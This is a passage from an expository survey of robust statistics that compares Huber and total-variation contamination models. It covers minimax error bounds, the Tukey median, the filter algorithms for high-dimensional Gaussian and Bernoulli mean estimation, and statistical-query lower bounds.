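The constants do not depend on P, Q or ε. The left inequality holds because the TV adversary can do everything that Huber's can. The right inequality is harder to prove because Huber's adversary cannot imitate the deletion of a rare outcome, even with a much larger budget, so the proof compares the clipping limits. If both models had the same limits, the squared Hellinger distances under the two models would differ by at most a factor of 2. Huber's limits at budget 2ε are at least as close to 1 as the TV limits at budget ε, and limits closer to 1 make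 testing harder. For the original wheels, Huber's limits are 0.841 and 1.153 at a 2% budget, and the TV limits are 0.837 and 1.157 at a 1% budget.

The factor of 2 cannot be smaller in general. If Huber's adversary has a budget of only 1.9ε in the wheel example, P keeps slightly more greens than Q, and for small enough ε this excess still reveals the wheel much sooner than the reds and blacks do.

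This paper is the first to work out the least favourable distributions for subtractive contamination, six decades after Huber. Its bounds are n_Sub(ε) ≲ n_TV(ε) ≲ n_Sub((2+κ)ε) and n_Sub(ε) ≲ n_Hub(ε) ≲ n_Sub((1+κ)ε), for any fixed κ > 0 and small enough ε. The constants depend on κ, which cannot be zero. Sometimes the subtractive test has no upper limit. With the original wheels and a 1% budget, an adversary who only deletes cannot remove all of P's greens or give Q any, so a single green is still proof of P.

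### When the budget is uncertain

A small change in ε can change the sample size enormously. Suppose the wheels are made more alike again, so that P lands on green twice in a million spins and differs from Q by ten in a million on red and eight in a million on black. Then 1/h² is about 16 billion with a TV budget of one in a million, but about 100 million with a budget of 0.9 in a million. In general, for any t between 0 and 1/2, Vallinayagam and colleagues give examples where raising the budget from ε − ε^(1+t) to ε increases the sample size from about 1/ε^(1+2t) to about 1/ε². The same happens under Huber contamination, and the sample size is even more sensitive under deletion alone. In all three models, changing the budget by no more than a small multiple of ε² changes the sample size by at most a constant factor.

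A learner who overestimates ε may therefore collect far more data than necessary. Underestimating it is worse. If the learner sets the limits for 0.9 in a million but the adversary has one in a million, the adversary can make Q's spins favour P on average, and the probability of a wrong answer then tends to 1 as the data accumulate.

Chen and colleagues think the main weakness of Huber's test is that it requires knowing ε, which nobody can estimate when the outliers may have any distribution. They recommend the Scheffé test, which uses only the event where P and Q differ most. It does not need ε, but it can waste evidence. For the one-in-a-million wheels, it counts blacks and greens together, so even with clean data it needs on the order of 10 billion spins, while the likelihood ratio test needs on the order of 500,000.

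If ε is at most a quarter of the TV distance t between P and Q, contamination under any of the three models can at most square the number of samples needed to distinguish them, up to constants. This is because the Scheffé test succeeds with about 1/t² samples under all three models, and even clean data require about 1/t.

### Choosing from a list of candidates

A learner can reduce estimating an unknown distribution to comparisons of this kind. The learner first lists finitely many candidates such that every member of the family is within a small TV distance γ of one of them, and then picks one candidate from the list. Computer scientists call this second step hypothesis selection.

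One way to pick a candidate is a tournament, which runs a Scheffé test on every pair and outputs the candidate with the most wins. Yannis Yatracos proposed another way in 1985, the minimum-distance method. For each pair of candidates, it takes the set of outcomes that are more likely under one than under the other, and measures how often the data fall in that set. It then outputs the candidate whose largest gap between probability and observed frequency, across all these sets, is smallest.

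This tolerates both kinds of contamination because the probability of any event changes by at most ε, whether the adversary only adds data or also deletes it. Let P be the true distribution, C a candidate within γ of P, and η the largest sampling error in any of the frequencies. Then C matches every observed frequency to within ε + γ + η, and the output C′ matches them at least as well. The sets include the one on which C and C′ differ most, so C and C′ are at most 2(ε + γ + η) apart. By the triangle inequality, C′ is within 2ε + 3γ + 2η of P.

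A finer list and more data shrink γ and η, which leaves the minimum-distance method with an error of about 2ε. No method can guarantee an error below half the indistinguishability threshold. This lower bound is about ε/2 under Huber contamination and ε under TV contamination, so the minimum-distance method is within a factor of about 4 of the best possible error in Huber's model and a factor of 2 in the TV model.

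Even a long list of candidates needs little data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 92,000 samples keep every frequency for 1,000 candidates within one percentage point of its expected value, with probability 99%. For a million candidates, 161,000 samples are enough.

Chen and colleagues analysed the tournament under Huber contamination. If m(γ) is the length of the shortest list with spacing γ, the squared TV error is of order

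min over γ of {log m(γ)/N + γ²} + ε².

The expression in braces is the usual error for clean data, and under mild conditions no method achieves a better order. For densities on the interval from 0 to 1 with about one derivative, this error is of order N^(−2/3). With a million samples, the data can therefore contain on the order of 10,000 outliers before the total error grows beyond its usual order.

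Measuring closeness by TV distance matters because Huber's adversary, at contamination level ε, can move a distribution by a Hellinger distance of order √ε. An estimator built on the earlier robust tests of Lucien Le Cam and Lucien Birgé, which use Hellinger distance, would therefore have an error of order √ε, or about 10% instead of 1% when ε = 1%.

*Sharp Inequalities between Total Variation and Hellinger Distances for Gaussian Mixtures* (Jung and Gao, 2026) also applies the method to mixtures of Gaussians whose centres lie in a bounded region. It treats Huber contamination as a special case of TV misspecification and obtains a squared TV error of order ε² + (log N)^(d+1)/N. The corruption term is the same as for a single Gaussian, but the sampling term quickly makes the bound uninformative as d grows.

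The argument needs a finite list of candidates. For Gaussians with an unrestricted mean, the learner can first find a rough location, for example with the median of each coordinate, and list only candidates near it. Some families do not allow this, and some of those can be learned under additions but not under deletions.

### The Tukey median

The Tukey median works directly on the data and needs no list. It is the deepest point, where the depth of x is the smallest share that a flat cut through x leaves on one side:

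depth(x) = min over directions u of the share of data with u·X ≥ u·x

*When does the Tukey Median work?* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) bounds the Tukey median's error under both models. The reasoning is simple for a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction.

Every cut through the true mean μ has half the Gaussian on each side. Huber's adversary leaves at least (1 − ε)/2 of the data on each side, so μ has depth at least (1 − ε)/2, and the deepest point T is at least as deep. Outliers make up at most ε of the data, so at least 1/2 − ε/(1−ε) of the Gaussian's mass must lie beyond T in every direction, including directly away from μ. For small ε, T must therefore lie within about √(2π)·ε, or 2.5ε, of μ.

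The TV adversary can lower the depth of μ to 1/2 − ε by deleting data on one side, and can again add ε to T's depth with fake points. The Gaussian mass beyond T can then be as low as 1/2 − 2ε, which doubles the error bound to about 5ε. Neither bound depends on the number of coordinates.

In two or more dimensions, the bound for Huber's adversary is exact, and the adversary reaches it by putting all the outliers on a single point. At ε = 1%, this point is 0.025 standard deviations from the mean, in the densest part of the data, where no outlier looks suspicious. Under this attack, the Tukey median is exactly that point.

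The models differ more clearly when ε is large. The breakdown point is the smallest ε at which an adversary can push an estimate arbitrarily far away. For distributions that look symmetric about the same centre from every direction, Zhu and colleagues prove that the Tukey median's breakdown point in three or more dimensions is 1/3 under Huber contamination but 1/4 under TV contamination. Their TV example starts with a quarter of the mass on each corner of a square in three-dimensional space. The adversary moves the mass at one corner far above the square, so the four points form a tall pyramid. Every point of the pyramid then has depth 1/4, including the distant tip, so the tip is a Tukey median.

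This weakness comes from the Tukey median, not from the problem itself. Zhu and colleagues show that a close variant of the minimum-distance method that compares frequencies on half-spaces tolerates TV contamination up to 1/2.

With finite data, the Tukey median comes within a constant factor of these bounds under either model once N is of order d/ε². *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* proves that, under Huber contamination, no estimator has error of smaller order than the Tukey median's √(d/N) + ε. The Tukey median can therefore tolerate on the order of √(Nd) outliers without losing its usual accuracy, compared with √N for the coordinate-by-coordinate median. For a million samples with 100 coordinates, that is about 10,000 outliers compared with 1,000.

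### The price of deletion for the mean

The indistinguishability thresholds give the exact unavoidable error for a Gaussian mean in one dimension. Two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means a small distance Δ apart have a TV distance of about 0.4Δ, or more precisely Δ/√(2π), as the University of Washington's *Lecture 2* (2025) derives. Huber's adversary can make them indistinguishable if this distance is at most about ε, so Δ can be as large as √(2π)·ε. An estimate halfway between the two means is then off by √(π/2)·ε, or about 1.25ε. The TV adversary's threshold is twice as high, so the error is √(2π)·ε, or about 2.5ε, as in the clinic example.

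For any ε below 1/2, the best possible error is exactly Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−ε))) under Huber contamination and Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε) under TV contamination, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The ordinary median achieves both when data are unlimited.

| ε | Huber | TV |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.28 |
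| 49% | 2.06 | 2.33 |

These errors are in standard deviations. Deletion nearly doubles the error when ε is small, but increases it by only about 13% when almost half the data is bad.

If the learner knows only that the standard deviation is at most 1, allowing deletion increases the error by an even smaller factor. Two distributions in this family at TV distance t can have means up to 2√(t/(1−t)) apart. Substituting the two thresholds gives an unavoidable error of √(ε/(1−2ε)) under Huber contamination and √(2ε/(1−2ε)) under TV contamination, which is larger by a factor of √2 at every ε.

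In many dimensions nobody has matched the one-dimensional constants, but the gap is small. In Huber's model, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a lower bound equivalent to 1.25ε and describe a way to reach about 1.77ε. The learner estimates the mean along every direction separately. Each estimate confines the true mean to a slab, a region between two parallel planes, whose width is twice the one-dimensional error. The slabs intersect in a convex region no wider than that in any direction, and by a classical theorem such a region fits inside a ball whose radius is √2 times the one-dimensional error. The learner uses the centre of the ball as its estimate. The same geometry gives about 3.5ε under TV contamination, so allowing deletion again doubles the error.

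The newest result covers budgets close to one half. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, let an adversary see the sample and replace up to k = εN of its points. For a Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, the best possible squared error is of the order of the larger of these two terms:

σ²d/(N(1−2ε)) and σ²ε²·log(e/(1−2ε))

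If k of the N points are bad, the sampling term is the same as for N − 2k clean points. In effect, each bad point cancels a good one, so 1,000 points with 450 bad ones have about the same sampling term as 100 clean ones. The corruption term is of the same order as under Huber contamination for every ε below one half. Knowing that most coordinates of the mean are zero reduces the sampling term but does not change the corruption term.

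For all these estimation problems, deletion therefore worsens accuracy by at most a constant factor. The obstacle in high dimensions is running time, which is exponential in d for the minimum-distance method, the tournament, the Tukey median and the slabs. When d = 50, a grid of candidate means with ten values per coordinate has 10⁵⁰ members. About 1.2 million samples would be enough to measure all the frequencies for this list to within one percentage point, but no computer could go through the list.

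The Tukey median is hard to compute because exposing a bad candidate requires finding the right cut. Random cuts rarely help, because a high-dimensional dataset projected onto a random direction looks Gaussian with high probability, even when it contains outliers that are obvious in the right direction. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation* extends depth to covariance matrices and reaches the same order of error. Its software is practical up to about ten dimensions.

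## 2016: The first fast algorithms for high-dimensional data

According to *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians*, every polynomial-time estimator known before 2016 for a Gaussian mean, including the coordinate-by-coordinate median, had an error of order ε√d. With 1% bad data and 10,000 coordinates, that is about 1 standard deviation.

### Where the factor √d comes from

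Estimating each coordinate separately is not the only way to lose a factor of √d. Methods that treat each data point as a whole lose it too. (From here on, the good data are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction, unless stated otherwise.)

One such method discards every point that lies too far from the rest and averages what remains. In 10,000 dimensions, each coordinate adds about 1 to a point's squared distance from the mean, so nearly all good points lie about 100 standard deviations away. An adversary can put the bad 1% at the same distance, all in one direction. A distance cut-off can't separate them from the good points, so they move the average by 1 standard deviation.

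Another estimator is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, which a computer can find quickly. Each data point in effect pulls on the candidate with the same force, whatever its distance. If the outliers lie very far away in one direction, they pull the candidate that way with total force ε. The good points are about √d away and almost perpendicular to this direction, so when the candidate has moved a distance t, they pull it back with a force of only about t/√d. The forces balance at t ≈ ε√d. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) proved a lower bound of this order on the geometric median's error.

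To keep the error below 0.1 in 10,000 dimensions, these methods need the share of bad data to be below about 0.1%.

In 2016, two groups independently developed the first fast algorithms for robust estimation in high dimensions. Lai and colleagues worked with Huber contamination, while Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues allowed strong contamination in a paper later expanded as *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2019). Both groups relied on the fact that outliers cannot move the mean far without also increasing the variance.

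### Outliers that move the mean add variance

Take any direction v, and suppose that a fraction ε of the data are outliers whose average lies a distance D from the average of the good points along v. The outliers then move the sample mean by εD along v. The variance along v becomes

(1 − ε) + εs² + ε(1 − ε)D²,

where s² is the variance of the outliers around their own average. The last term is the important one. If the mean has moved by m = εD, this term is about m²/ε. To move the mean by 0.1, for example, 1% of the data must lie 10 standard deviations away on average, which roughly doubles the variance. To move it by 1, they must raise the variance to about 100.

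Conversely, if no direction has variance above 1 + λ, the outliers have moved the mean by at most about √(ε(λ + ε)). A learner can therefore check whether the sample mean is reliable without knowing the true mean or which points are outliers.

Kamath describes a simple but slow algorithm based on a version of this argument that also covers deletions. It checks large subsets of the data until it finds one with no unusually large variance in any direction, then outputs that subset's mean. With 1,000 points, of which 10 are bad, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets of 990 points.

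### The filter

The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues, called a filter, finds a suitable subset by removing points in rounds:

1. Discard any points that are much farther from the others than Gaussian points would be. With high probability, this removes no good points.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
3. Find the direction v in which the variance differs most from 1. If the difference is at most a constant times ε·log(1/ε), output the mean and stop.
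4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the sample mean along v, and find a distance beyond which there are far more points than a Gaussian would produce.
5. Remove all points beyond that distance and return to step 2.

Step 3 is fast because the covariance matrix Σ determines the variance in every direction, which is vᵀΣv along a unit vector v. The largest variance is the top eigenvalue of Σ, and it occurs along the top eigenvector. Standard methods compute both quickly, for example by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by Σ. The filter therefore doesn't need to search through exponentially many directions, unlike the Tukey median.

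Step 4 compares the data with the tails of a Gaussian. In any given direction, at most a share 2·exp(−T²/2) of a Gaussian's mass lies more than T standard deviations from its mean. The filter looks for a T such that the share of points farther than T + δ from the sample mean exceeds 8·exp(−T²/2). The allowance δ = 3√(ελ), where λ is now the size of the variance's deviation from 1, covers the error in the sample mean. A further small term covers random variation in the sample. The filter removes the points beyond this cut-off, and at least about three quarters of them are outliers, because good points make up a share of at most about 2·exp(−T²/2) of the data there.

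A suitable T always exists when the excess variance is large enough. If none did, then for every T, outliers farther out than T would make up at most about 8·exp(−T²/2) of the data, and also at most ε. Outliers that satisfy both limits can add at most about 2ε(log(8/ε) + 1) to the variance, apart from the allowance δ. For ε = 1%, this bound is about 0.15.

The table shows what happens in three cases where all the outliers lie at a single distance in one direction, with ε = 1%.

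| Distance of outliers | Shift in the mean | Variance in that direction | Result of step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | a cut-off removes them all |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.24 | a cut-off removes them all |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.08 | no cut-off qualifies |

The test cannot separate outliers at distance 3 from genuine extreme values. In general, the adversary can hide outliers about √(2·log(1/ε)) standard deviations from the mean, which shifts the mean by about ε√(2·log(1/ε)). The filter's error is therefore of order ε√log(1/ε) instead of ε.

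An adversary can also spread the outliers over many directions, so one round may not be enough. To show that the filter stops, Diakonikolas and colleagues track the number of bad points remaining in the data plus the number of good points missing from it. This total is at most 2εN at the start, and each round lowers it by at least εN divided by d and some logarithmic factors. Since the total cannot fall below zero, the filter stops within a number of rounds roughly proportional to d. Some outliers may remain, but the variance check guarantees that they have little effect on the mean.

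With a sample of order d/ε², up to logarithmic factors, the final error is O(ε√log(1/ε)) with high probability. Ignoring constants, this is about 0.02 for ε = 1% in any dimension. The paper also gives a slower method that needs slightly fewer samples. It assigns weights to the points instead of removing them, and finds suitable weights by convex optimization.

### Halving the space

Lai and colleagues started from the same link between mean and variance, but they did not rely on the top eigenvector alone, because an adversary can make it point the wrong way. Suppose the data has 10,000 coordinates and 1% of the points are outliers. The adversary puts a tenth of the outliers 100 standard deviations from the mean along one axis, half on each side, which adds 10 to the variance there without moving the mean. The rest go 30 standard deviations out along a second axis, all on one side, which moves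 the mean by 0.27 but adds only about 8 to the variance. The top eigenvector then points along the first axis, where the mean has not moved.

The filter deals with this by removing the decoys on the first axis and trying again. Lai and colleagues instead keep half of the directions at once:

1. Give each point a weight that shrinks with its distance from the coordinate-wise median, so that outliers far beyond distance √d hardly count.
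2. Compute the weighted covariance matrix and split the space into two halves, one spanned by the d/2 eigenvectors with the largest variance and the other by the rest.
3. In the low-variance half, use the sample mean.
4. In the high-variance half, start again from step 1, until only one dimension is left. There, use the median.

The outliers can move the mean only slightly in the low-variance half because the total variance they can add is limited. After the weighting, each outlier adds at most order d to the total over all directions, so together they add at most order εd. They therefore cannot add more than order ε in all of the top d/2 directions at once. Every direction in the other half has even less excess variance, so by the earlier bound the mean has moved by at most order ε there.

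Each halving contributes an error of order ε in a different part of the space. With 10,000 coordinates, there are about 13 halvings. The parts are perpendicular, so the squared errors add, and the total error is of order ε√log d.

Lai and colleagues reported that their Matlab code took at most a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points with 500 coordinates.

### Comparing the two results

| | Diakonikolas and colleagues | Lai and colleagues |
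|---|---|---|
| Adversary | strong contamination | Huber |
| Error in the mean, same variance in every direction | ε√log(1/ε) | ε√log d |
| With ε = 1% and d = 10,000 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| With ε = 1% and d = 1,000,000 | 0.021 | 0.037 |
| Error in the mean, unknown covariance | ε, up to logarithmic factors | √(ε·log d) |

The numbers leave out constants, which could easily matter more than the difference between the two columns. When d is below 1/ε, √log d is smaller than √log(1/ε), but only the error of Diakonikolas and colleagues stays bounded as d grows. The two results also assume different contamination models. The algorithm of Lai and colleagues can be extended to TV contamination, but according to *Statistical Query Lower Bounds* its error then rises to order ε√(log d·log(1/ε)), or about 0.065 for 10,000 coordinates.

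The gap is wider when the covariance is also unknown. Diakonikolas and colleagues first take differences between pairs of data points, which cancels the mean and leaves only the covariance to estimate. They then rescale the data with this estimate and run the algorithm for the mean. The resulting Gaussian is within O(ε·log^(3/2)(1/ε)) of the true one in TV distance, using on the order of d²/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors.

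The bounds of Lai and colleagues for unknown covariance do not give bounds on TV distance, because they measure error on the same scale in every direction. If the standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, an error of 0.1 is minor in the first but is ten standard deviations in the second.

The method of Lai and colleagues, however, applies to many more distributions, because it requires only a bound on the fourth moment (the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean), which limits how heavy the tails can be. Under this assumption, if the variance is the same in every direction, the error is of order ε^(3/4)·√log d.

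The power 3/4 is the best possible, even in one dimension and under Huber contamination. For example, a variable that is −1 or 1 with equal probability has mean 0. If Huber's adversary adds 1% of points at 3.16, so that ε = 0.01, the resulting distribution is also in the family, but its mean is about 0.032. A learner cannot tell whether the points at 3.16 are outliers, and the two possible means differ by ε^(3/4).

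### Independent bits

Diakonikolas and colleagues also adapted the filter to Bernoulli product distributions, in which each record is a string of d independent bits and bit i equals 1 with probability pᵢ. The probabilities pᵢ determine the distribution, so the task is again to estimate a mean.

For the Gaussian, the filter compares the data's covariance matrix with the one clean data would have, which is known in advance. For bits, the diagonal entries of the clean covariance matrix are the variances pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which depend on the unknown pᵢ. The other entries are zero because the bits are independent.

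The algorithm therefore sets the diagonal to zero. On clean data, the remaining matrix is close to zero everywhere, so a large eigenvalue is evidence of outliers. With the diagonal included, a fair bit would contribute an entry of 0.25, far more than the deviations of order ε·log(1/ε) that the filter needs to detect. A bit's squared deviation from its mean is at most 1, so a fraction ε of outliers can add at most ε to any diagonal entry, and removing the diagonal loses little information about them.

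Suppose each good record has 10,000 independent fair bits and the other 1% of records are all ones. Each bit then equals 1 in 50.5% of the records. Over 10,000 bits, these errors of half a percentage point add up to a TV error of about 0.38. The covariance between any two bits is only about 0.0025, a correlation of 1%. But because there are so many pairs, the covariance matrix with its diagonal set to zero has a top eigenvalue of about 25. The eigenvector gives equal weight to every bit, so step 4 is equivalent to counting the ones in each record. Good records have about 5,000 ones, with a standard deviation of 50, and bad records have 10,000.

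The rest of the algorithm is almost unchanged, because weighted sums of independent bits satisfy the Gaussian tail bound that the filter uses. The first step is unnecessary, since no string of bits can be very far from the others. The filter stops after at most d + 1 rounds, and the estimated vector of probabilities is within O(ε√log(1/ε)) of the true one.

If every pᵢ lies between c and 1 − c for some fixed c, such as 0.1, the TV error is also O(ε√log(1/ε)), which is nearly linear in ε, with a constant that grows like 1/√c. For arbitrary bits, the paper's guarantee is the weaker O(√(ε·log(1/ε))), because some bits may be almost always 0 or almost always 1. With ε = 1%, the two formulas give about 0.02 and 0.21 before constants. The weaker bound remained the best for any fast algorithm until Arulandu and colleagues improved it.

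The algorithm for arbitrary bits first finds each bit whose rarer value appears in less than an ε/d fraction of the records, and deletes the records with that value. It then divides each remaining bit by its estimated standard deviation, so that errors in bits with small variance count for more. This rescaling makes the tails heavier, so the Gaussian comparison in step 4 no longer works.

Instead, the algorithm chooses the cut-off at random so that a record's chance of removal is proportional to its squared deviation along v. When outliers cause most of the variance, they account for most of the expected removals.

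The sample sizes in these proofs are polynomial but very large. For 100 bits and ε = 1%, ignoring constant factors, the formula for balanced bits, d⁴/ε², gives 10¹² records, and the formula for arbitrary bits, d⁶/ε³, gives 10¹⁸. Diakonikolas and colleagues did not try to optimize these sample sizes, and they remark that methods like those for the Gaussian can bring them close to the minimum.

Lai and colleagues' theorem on fourth moments includes independent bits as a special case. If all bits have the same probability, and it is at least 1/2, the theorem gives an error of order √(ε·log d) in estimating the vector of probabilities.

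### What would be simpler without deletions

The proof for the filter describes the corrupted data as the clean sample, minus a set L of missing good points, plus a set E of outliers. Much of the analysis concerns L. The central lemma is that a small share of a Gaussian sample cannot be too extreme on average, so removing a share ε changes the mean by at most order ε√log(1/ε) and the variance in any direction by at most order ε·log(1/ε). If the adversary could only add points, L would be empty until the filter itself removed good points.

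Checking the variance would also be more informative if the adversary could only add outliers. Removing the highest 1% of a Gaussian along some direction lowers the variance there from 1 to about 0.94, which leaves room to add outliers without raising the variance above 1. If the adversary moves that 1% to a point 2.74 standard deviations below the mean, the variance is still 1, but the mean shifts by 0.054. An adversary who can only add outliers that make up 1% of the data, and who must keep the variance at 1, can shift the mean by only about 0.01.

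For binary data, Diakonikolas and colleagues give an example in which the error comes entirely from deleted records. Among records of ten fair bits, about one in 1,024 is all zeros. An adversary who can change slightly more than that share of the data replaces each all-zero record with a fresh draw from the true distribution, drawing again if the new record is also all zeros. Every bit is now 1 slightly more than half the time. With d bits, the share replaced is 2^(−d), or about ε, and the mean moves by about √d/2 times that share, which is again of order ε√log(1/ε). The data contain no unusual records for the filter to remove, and it cannot restore the missing ones. Huber's adversary could not do this, because at least a share 1 − ε of the all-zero records would remain.

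Huber contamination still requires some analysis of L, because the filter discards some good points along with the bad. The 2017 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues allows a loss of order ε/log(1/ε), which by the lemma changes the variance by at most order ε.

Lai and colleagues make a different simplification by using a new batch of samples at each halving, so the points in one batch are independent of the choices made on earlier ones. This would also work under TV contamination, where the adversary can delete, because every sample is still an independent draw from P′. But an adversary who sees the whole sample can coordinate the corruption across batches. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore prove that, with high probability, a clean sample has certain properties in all directions at once, and that the filter works whichever points the adversary then changes.

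Restricting the adversary to adding points would not by itself remove the factor √log(1/ε) from the filter's error. The outliers at distance 3 in the earlier table are all added points, and the filter cannot remove them because it checks only one direction at a time.

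## 2016–2018: The two models separate for Gaussian data

For a learner with unlimited time, an adversary who can delete data as well as add it roughly doubles the error in estimating a Gaussian mean. The increase is larger for polynomial-time algorithms. Under Huber contamination, one such algorithm reaches error of order ε. Under TV contamination, the known ones have error of order ε√log(1/ε) or worse, and there is good evidence that none can beat that order. The two errors differ by a factor of order √log(1/ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks, although very slowly.

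### Shifts that the variance does not reveal

The filter relies on the variance, which a TV adversary can keep from rising by moving one tail of the data to the other side. The simplest way is to reflect the tail. Suppose the clean data along some direction are standard Gaussian and the budget is 1%. The adversary flips the sign of the top 1% of values, those above 2.33, so that 2.5 becomes −2.5.

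Every point keeps its distance from the true mean, so the average squared distance from it is still exactly 1. The mean of the data, however, has moved by

2φ(2.33) ≈ 0.053,

where φ is the standard normal density. The top 1% used to contribute φ(2.33) ≈ 0.027 to the mean and now contributes the same amount with a minus sign. The variance around the new mean is 1 − 0.053², or about 0.997. The filter finds nothing to remove, and its estimate is off by 0.053. The median of the same data is off by only 0.025.

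Huber's adversary cannot do this. By the variance formula behind the filter, outliers with variance s² and an average at distance D from the true mean bring the total to (1 − ε) + εs² + ε(1 − ε)D². If the adversary keeps this at or below 1,

ε(1 − ε)D² ≤ ε − εs² ≤ ε, and so D² ≤ 1/(1 − ε).

The mean moves by εD, which is at most ε/√(1 − ε), or 0.01005 for ε = 1%. The adversary reaches this limit by putting all the outliers at one point, just over one standard deviation from the mean. (The limit is lower than the unavoidable error of 0.0125 under Huber contamination because the corruption that forces 0.0125 raises the variance to about 1.01.)

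| ε | Shift from reflecting the tail (TV) | Largest shift with variance at most 1 (Huber) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5ε | 1.05ε |
| 1% | 5.3ε | 1.005ε |
| 0.01% | 7.9ε | 1.00ε |
| 0.0001% | 9.9ε | 1.00ε |

The limit stays of order ε if the variance rises slightly. Under Huber contamination, the sample mean therefore has error O(ε) whenever the sample variance is at most 1 + O(ε) in every direction. Under TV contamination, the error can be of order ε√log(1/ε) even when the variance satisfies the same bound.

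A learner with one-dimensional data could still detect the reflection, because it makes the data lopsided. The average cubed deviation from the mean is 0 for a Gaussian and about −0.24 for the reflected data. In many dimensions, the learner doesn't know which direction to examine. With 10,000 coordinates there are about 170 billion different third-order averages to check, and a more careful adversary can make those match the Gaussian's too.

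### Matching many moments along a hidden direction

Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Alistair Stewart built a lower bound on this idea in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians*. In their construction, the adversary picks a direction v that the learner does not know. Along v, the data follow a one-dimensional distribution A. In all perpendicular directions they are exactly standard Gaussian. In terms of the budget ε, A has two properties:

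- It is within TV distance ε of a Gaussian whose mean is, say, 100ε, so the data are a legitimate corruption of a Gaussian with that mean along v.
- Its first m moments equal those of a Gaussian with mean 0, where m is of order log^(1/4)(1/ε).

The construction of A starts with the shifted Gaussian and leaves its far tails unchanged. On a central interval extending about √log(1/ε) to each side, it adds a polynomial that corrects the first m moments. The polynomial is negative in some places and positive in others, so the adversary must delete probability mass as well as add it.

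A learner who compares moments learns nothing from the first m moments. The moments of order m + 1 differ, but there are about d^(m+1) of them. Random directions don't help either, for the same reason that random cuts rarely reveal a bad candidate for the Tukey median.

The proof extends this to every SQ algorithm. Let P_v be the distribution with hidden direction v, let G be the standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and let t be the cosine of the angle between two possible directions v and v′. The correlation between the two distributions is

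∫ P_v P_v′/G − 1 = Σ tⁱaᵢ²,

where aᵢ is the average under A of the i-th Hermite polynomial, a standard polynomial of degree i, scaled to have variance 1 under a Gaussian. Because the first m moments match, a₁ to a_m are all zero, and the sum starts at t^(m+1). In d dimensions one can choose exponentially many directions whose cosines with one another are little more than 1/√d. With 10,000 coordinates and four matched moments, the leading term contains t⁵, or about 10⁻¹⁰.

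When so many distributions are nearly uncorrelated, the answer to any single query differs noticeably from the Gaussian answer for only a tiny fraction of them. The errors in an SQ algorithm's answers may be malicious, so every query can return the Gaussian answer until the algorithm has ruled out almost all directions. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025) state in *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* that an SQ algorithm needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d, or at least one query with a tolerance of about d^(−(m+1)/4), which corresponds to about d^((m+1)/2) samples.

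Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart conclude that an SQ algorithm that estimates a Gaussian mean under TV contamination with error O(ε) has complexity at least d^(Ω(log^(1/4)(1/ε))). For any c between 0 and 1/2, an error of order ε·log(1/ε)^(1/2−c) still requires complexity at least d^(Ω(log(1/ε)^(c/2))). The filter's error of order ε√log(1/ε) is therefore the best order that a polynomial-time SQ algorithm can achieve.

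They also give an SQ algorithm that reaches error O(ε) in time d^(O(√log(1/ε))), ignoring factors that depend only on ε. It starts from the filter's estimate and examines higher moments, up to order √log(1/ε). If one of these moments is far from its Gaussian value, the algorithm constructs a polynomial that is very large on many of the outliers and uses it to remove them. Afterward, the moments can be wrong only within a small subspace, which the algorithm searches exhaustively. This works because a corrupted Gaussian can match that many moments of another Gaussian only if their means differ by at most O(ε). The true exponent of d for SQ algorithms lies between log^(1/4)(1/ε) and √log(1/ε).

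For any fixed ε, both expressions are powers of d. The lower bound requires the power to grow as ε shrinks, which rules out a running time polynomial in both d and 1/ε. But the growth is very slow. As ε falls from 1% to 0.0001%, log^(1/4)(1/ε) rises only from 1.5 to 1.9. The possible gain in accuracy is also modest, a factor of √log(1/ε), which is 2.1 at ε = 1%. For realistic amounts of contamination, the constants omitted from the theorems could matter more than this factor.

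The paper notes that its bound does not apply in Huber's model. The variance calculation above explains why the method cannot work there. If the clean data have variance 1 in every direction, an additive adversary who matches even just the first two moments can hide a shift of at most ε/√(1 − ε), which is of no larger order than the unavoidable error. The paper also cites concurrent work that achieves error O(ε) in polynomial time under Huber contamination, and concludes that the two models differ in computational difficulty.

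### An algorithm for additions only

That concurrent work is *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, a 2017 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues that appeared at a conference in 2018. It considers an adversary that can only add points.

The original filter misses some added outliers because it checks only one direction at a time. A good point can be as far out as these outliers in one direction, but is very unlikely to be that far out in many perpendicular directions at once. Suppose each outlier lies 3 standard deviations from the mean along each of 20 perpendicular axes, on sides that vary from one outlier to the next. Along any single axis, the outliers look like ordinary extreme values. Over all 20 axes, an outlier's squared distance from the mean is 180. A good point's squared distance is about 20, and it exceeds 100 about once in a trillion times.

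The new algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Find the directions in which the variance exceeds 1 by more than a constant times ε.
2. If there are at least k of them, where k is of order log(1/ε), project the data onto k such directions, remove the points that are too far from the mean there, and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, split the space into the few directions with excess variance and all the rest.
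4. In the rest, use the sample mean.
5. In the few remaining directions, estimate the mean by exhaustive search, and combine the two estimates.

Step 4 has error of order ε because the variance there is at most 1 + O(ε). Step 5 uses the slab method, which is feasible here because there are only about log(1/ε) directions. Its running time is therefore a power of 1/ε.

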